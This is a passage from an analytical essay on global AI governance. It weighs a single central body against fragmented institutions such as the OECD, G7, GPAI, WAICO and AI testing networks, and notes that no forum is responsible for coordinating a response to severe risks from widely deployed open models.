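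One argument against governing AI through a single central body is that large organisations take years to set up and are hard to change afterwards, so they cope badly when the technology changes quickly. Strict rules also drive governments away, so a body that wants every government to join tends to end up with weak rules. Forum shopping can be useful because it lets weaker states escape a body that ignores them. Separate institutions also sometimes coordinate on their own, by dividing the work or copying what succeeds.

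Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for some time, so they advised watching whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or failing.

Recent experience supports the argument that broader forums reach shallower agreements. G20 members and the 88 endorsers in New Delhi could agree only on voluntary texts, while the EU, with 27 members, wrote rules with fines. It also supports the argument that informal networks move faster than treaties. The network of testing institutes produced joint guidance within two years, while the Council of Europe's convention has still not entered into force.

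Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only networked, distributed cooperation can keep up with AI, and that governments should extend such networks instead of consolidating them. Their argument is persuasive for testing methods, which a few dozen specialists can revise every few months. It is less persuasive for a dangerous incident, when somebody needs the authority to order a company to withdraw a model and a network can only share a warning.

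The Western-led track shows some signs of organising itself. GPAI merged its work with the OECD's, and the G7 gave its reporting framework to the OECD instead of hiring its own staff. Almost nothing comparable has happened between the two tracks. WAICO has no known agreement with the OECD or the testing network, and there is still no body to run the shared testing platforms proposed in China's Action Plan.

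That gap is more dangerous for severe risks than for training officials. If WAICO and the OECD both teach Kenyan officials how to buy AI systems, the worst result is some duplicated work, and competition may improve the courses. But a Chinese open model can be running on computers in a hundred countries within days of its release. If a British tester then found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, no forum would be responsible for bringing together the tester, the Chinese developer and those countries' governments.
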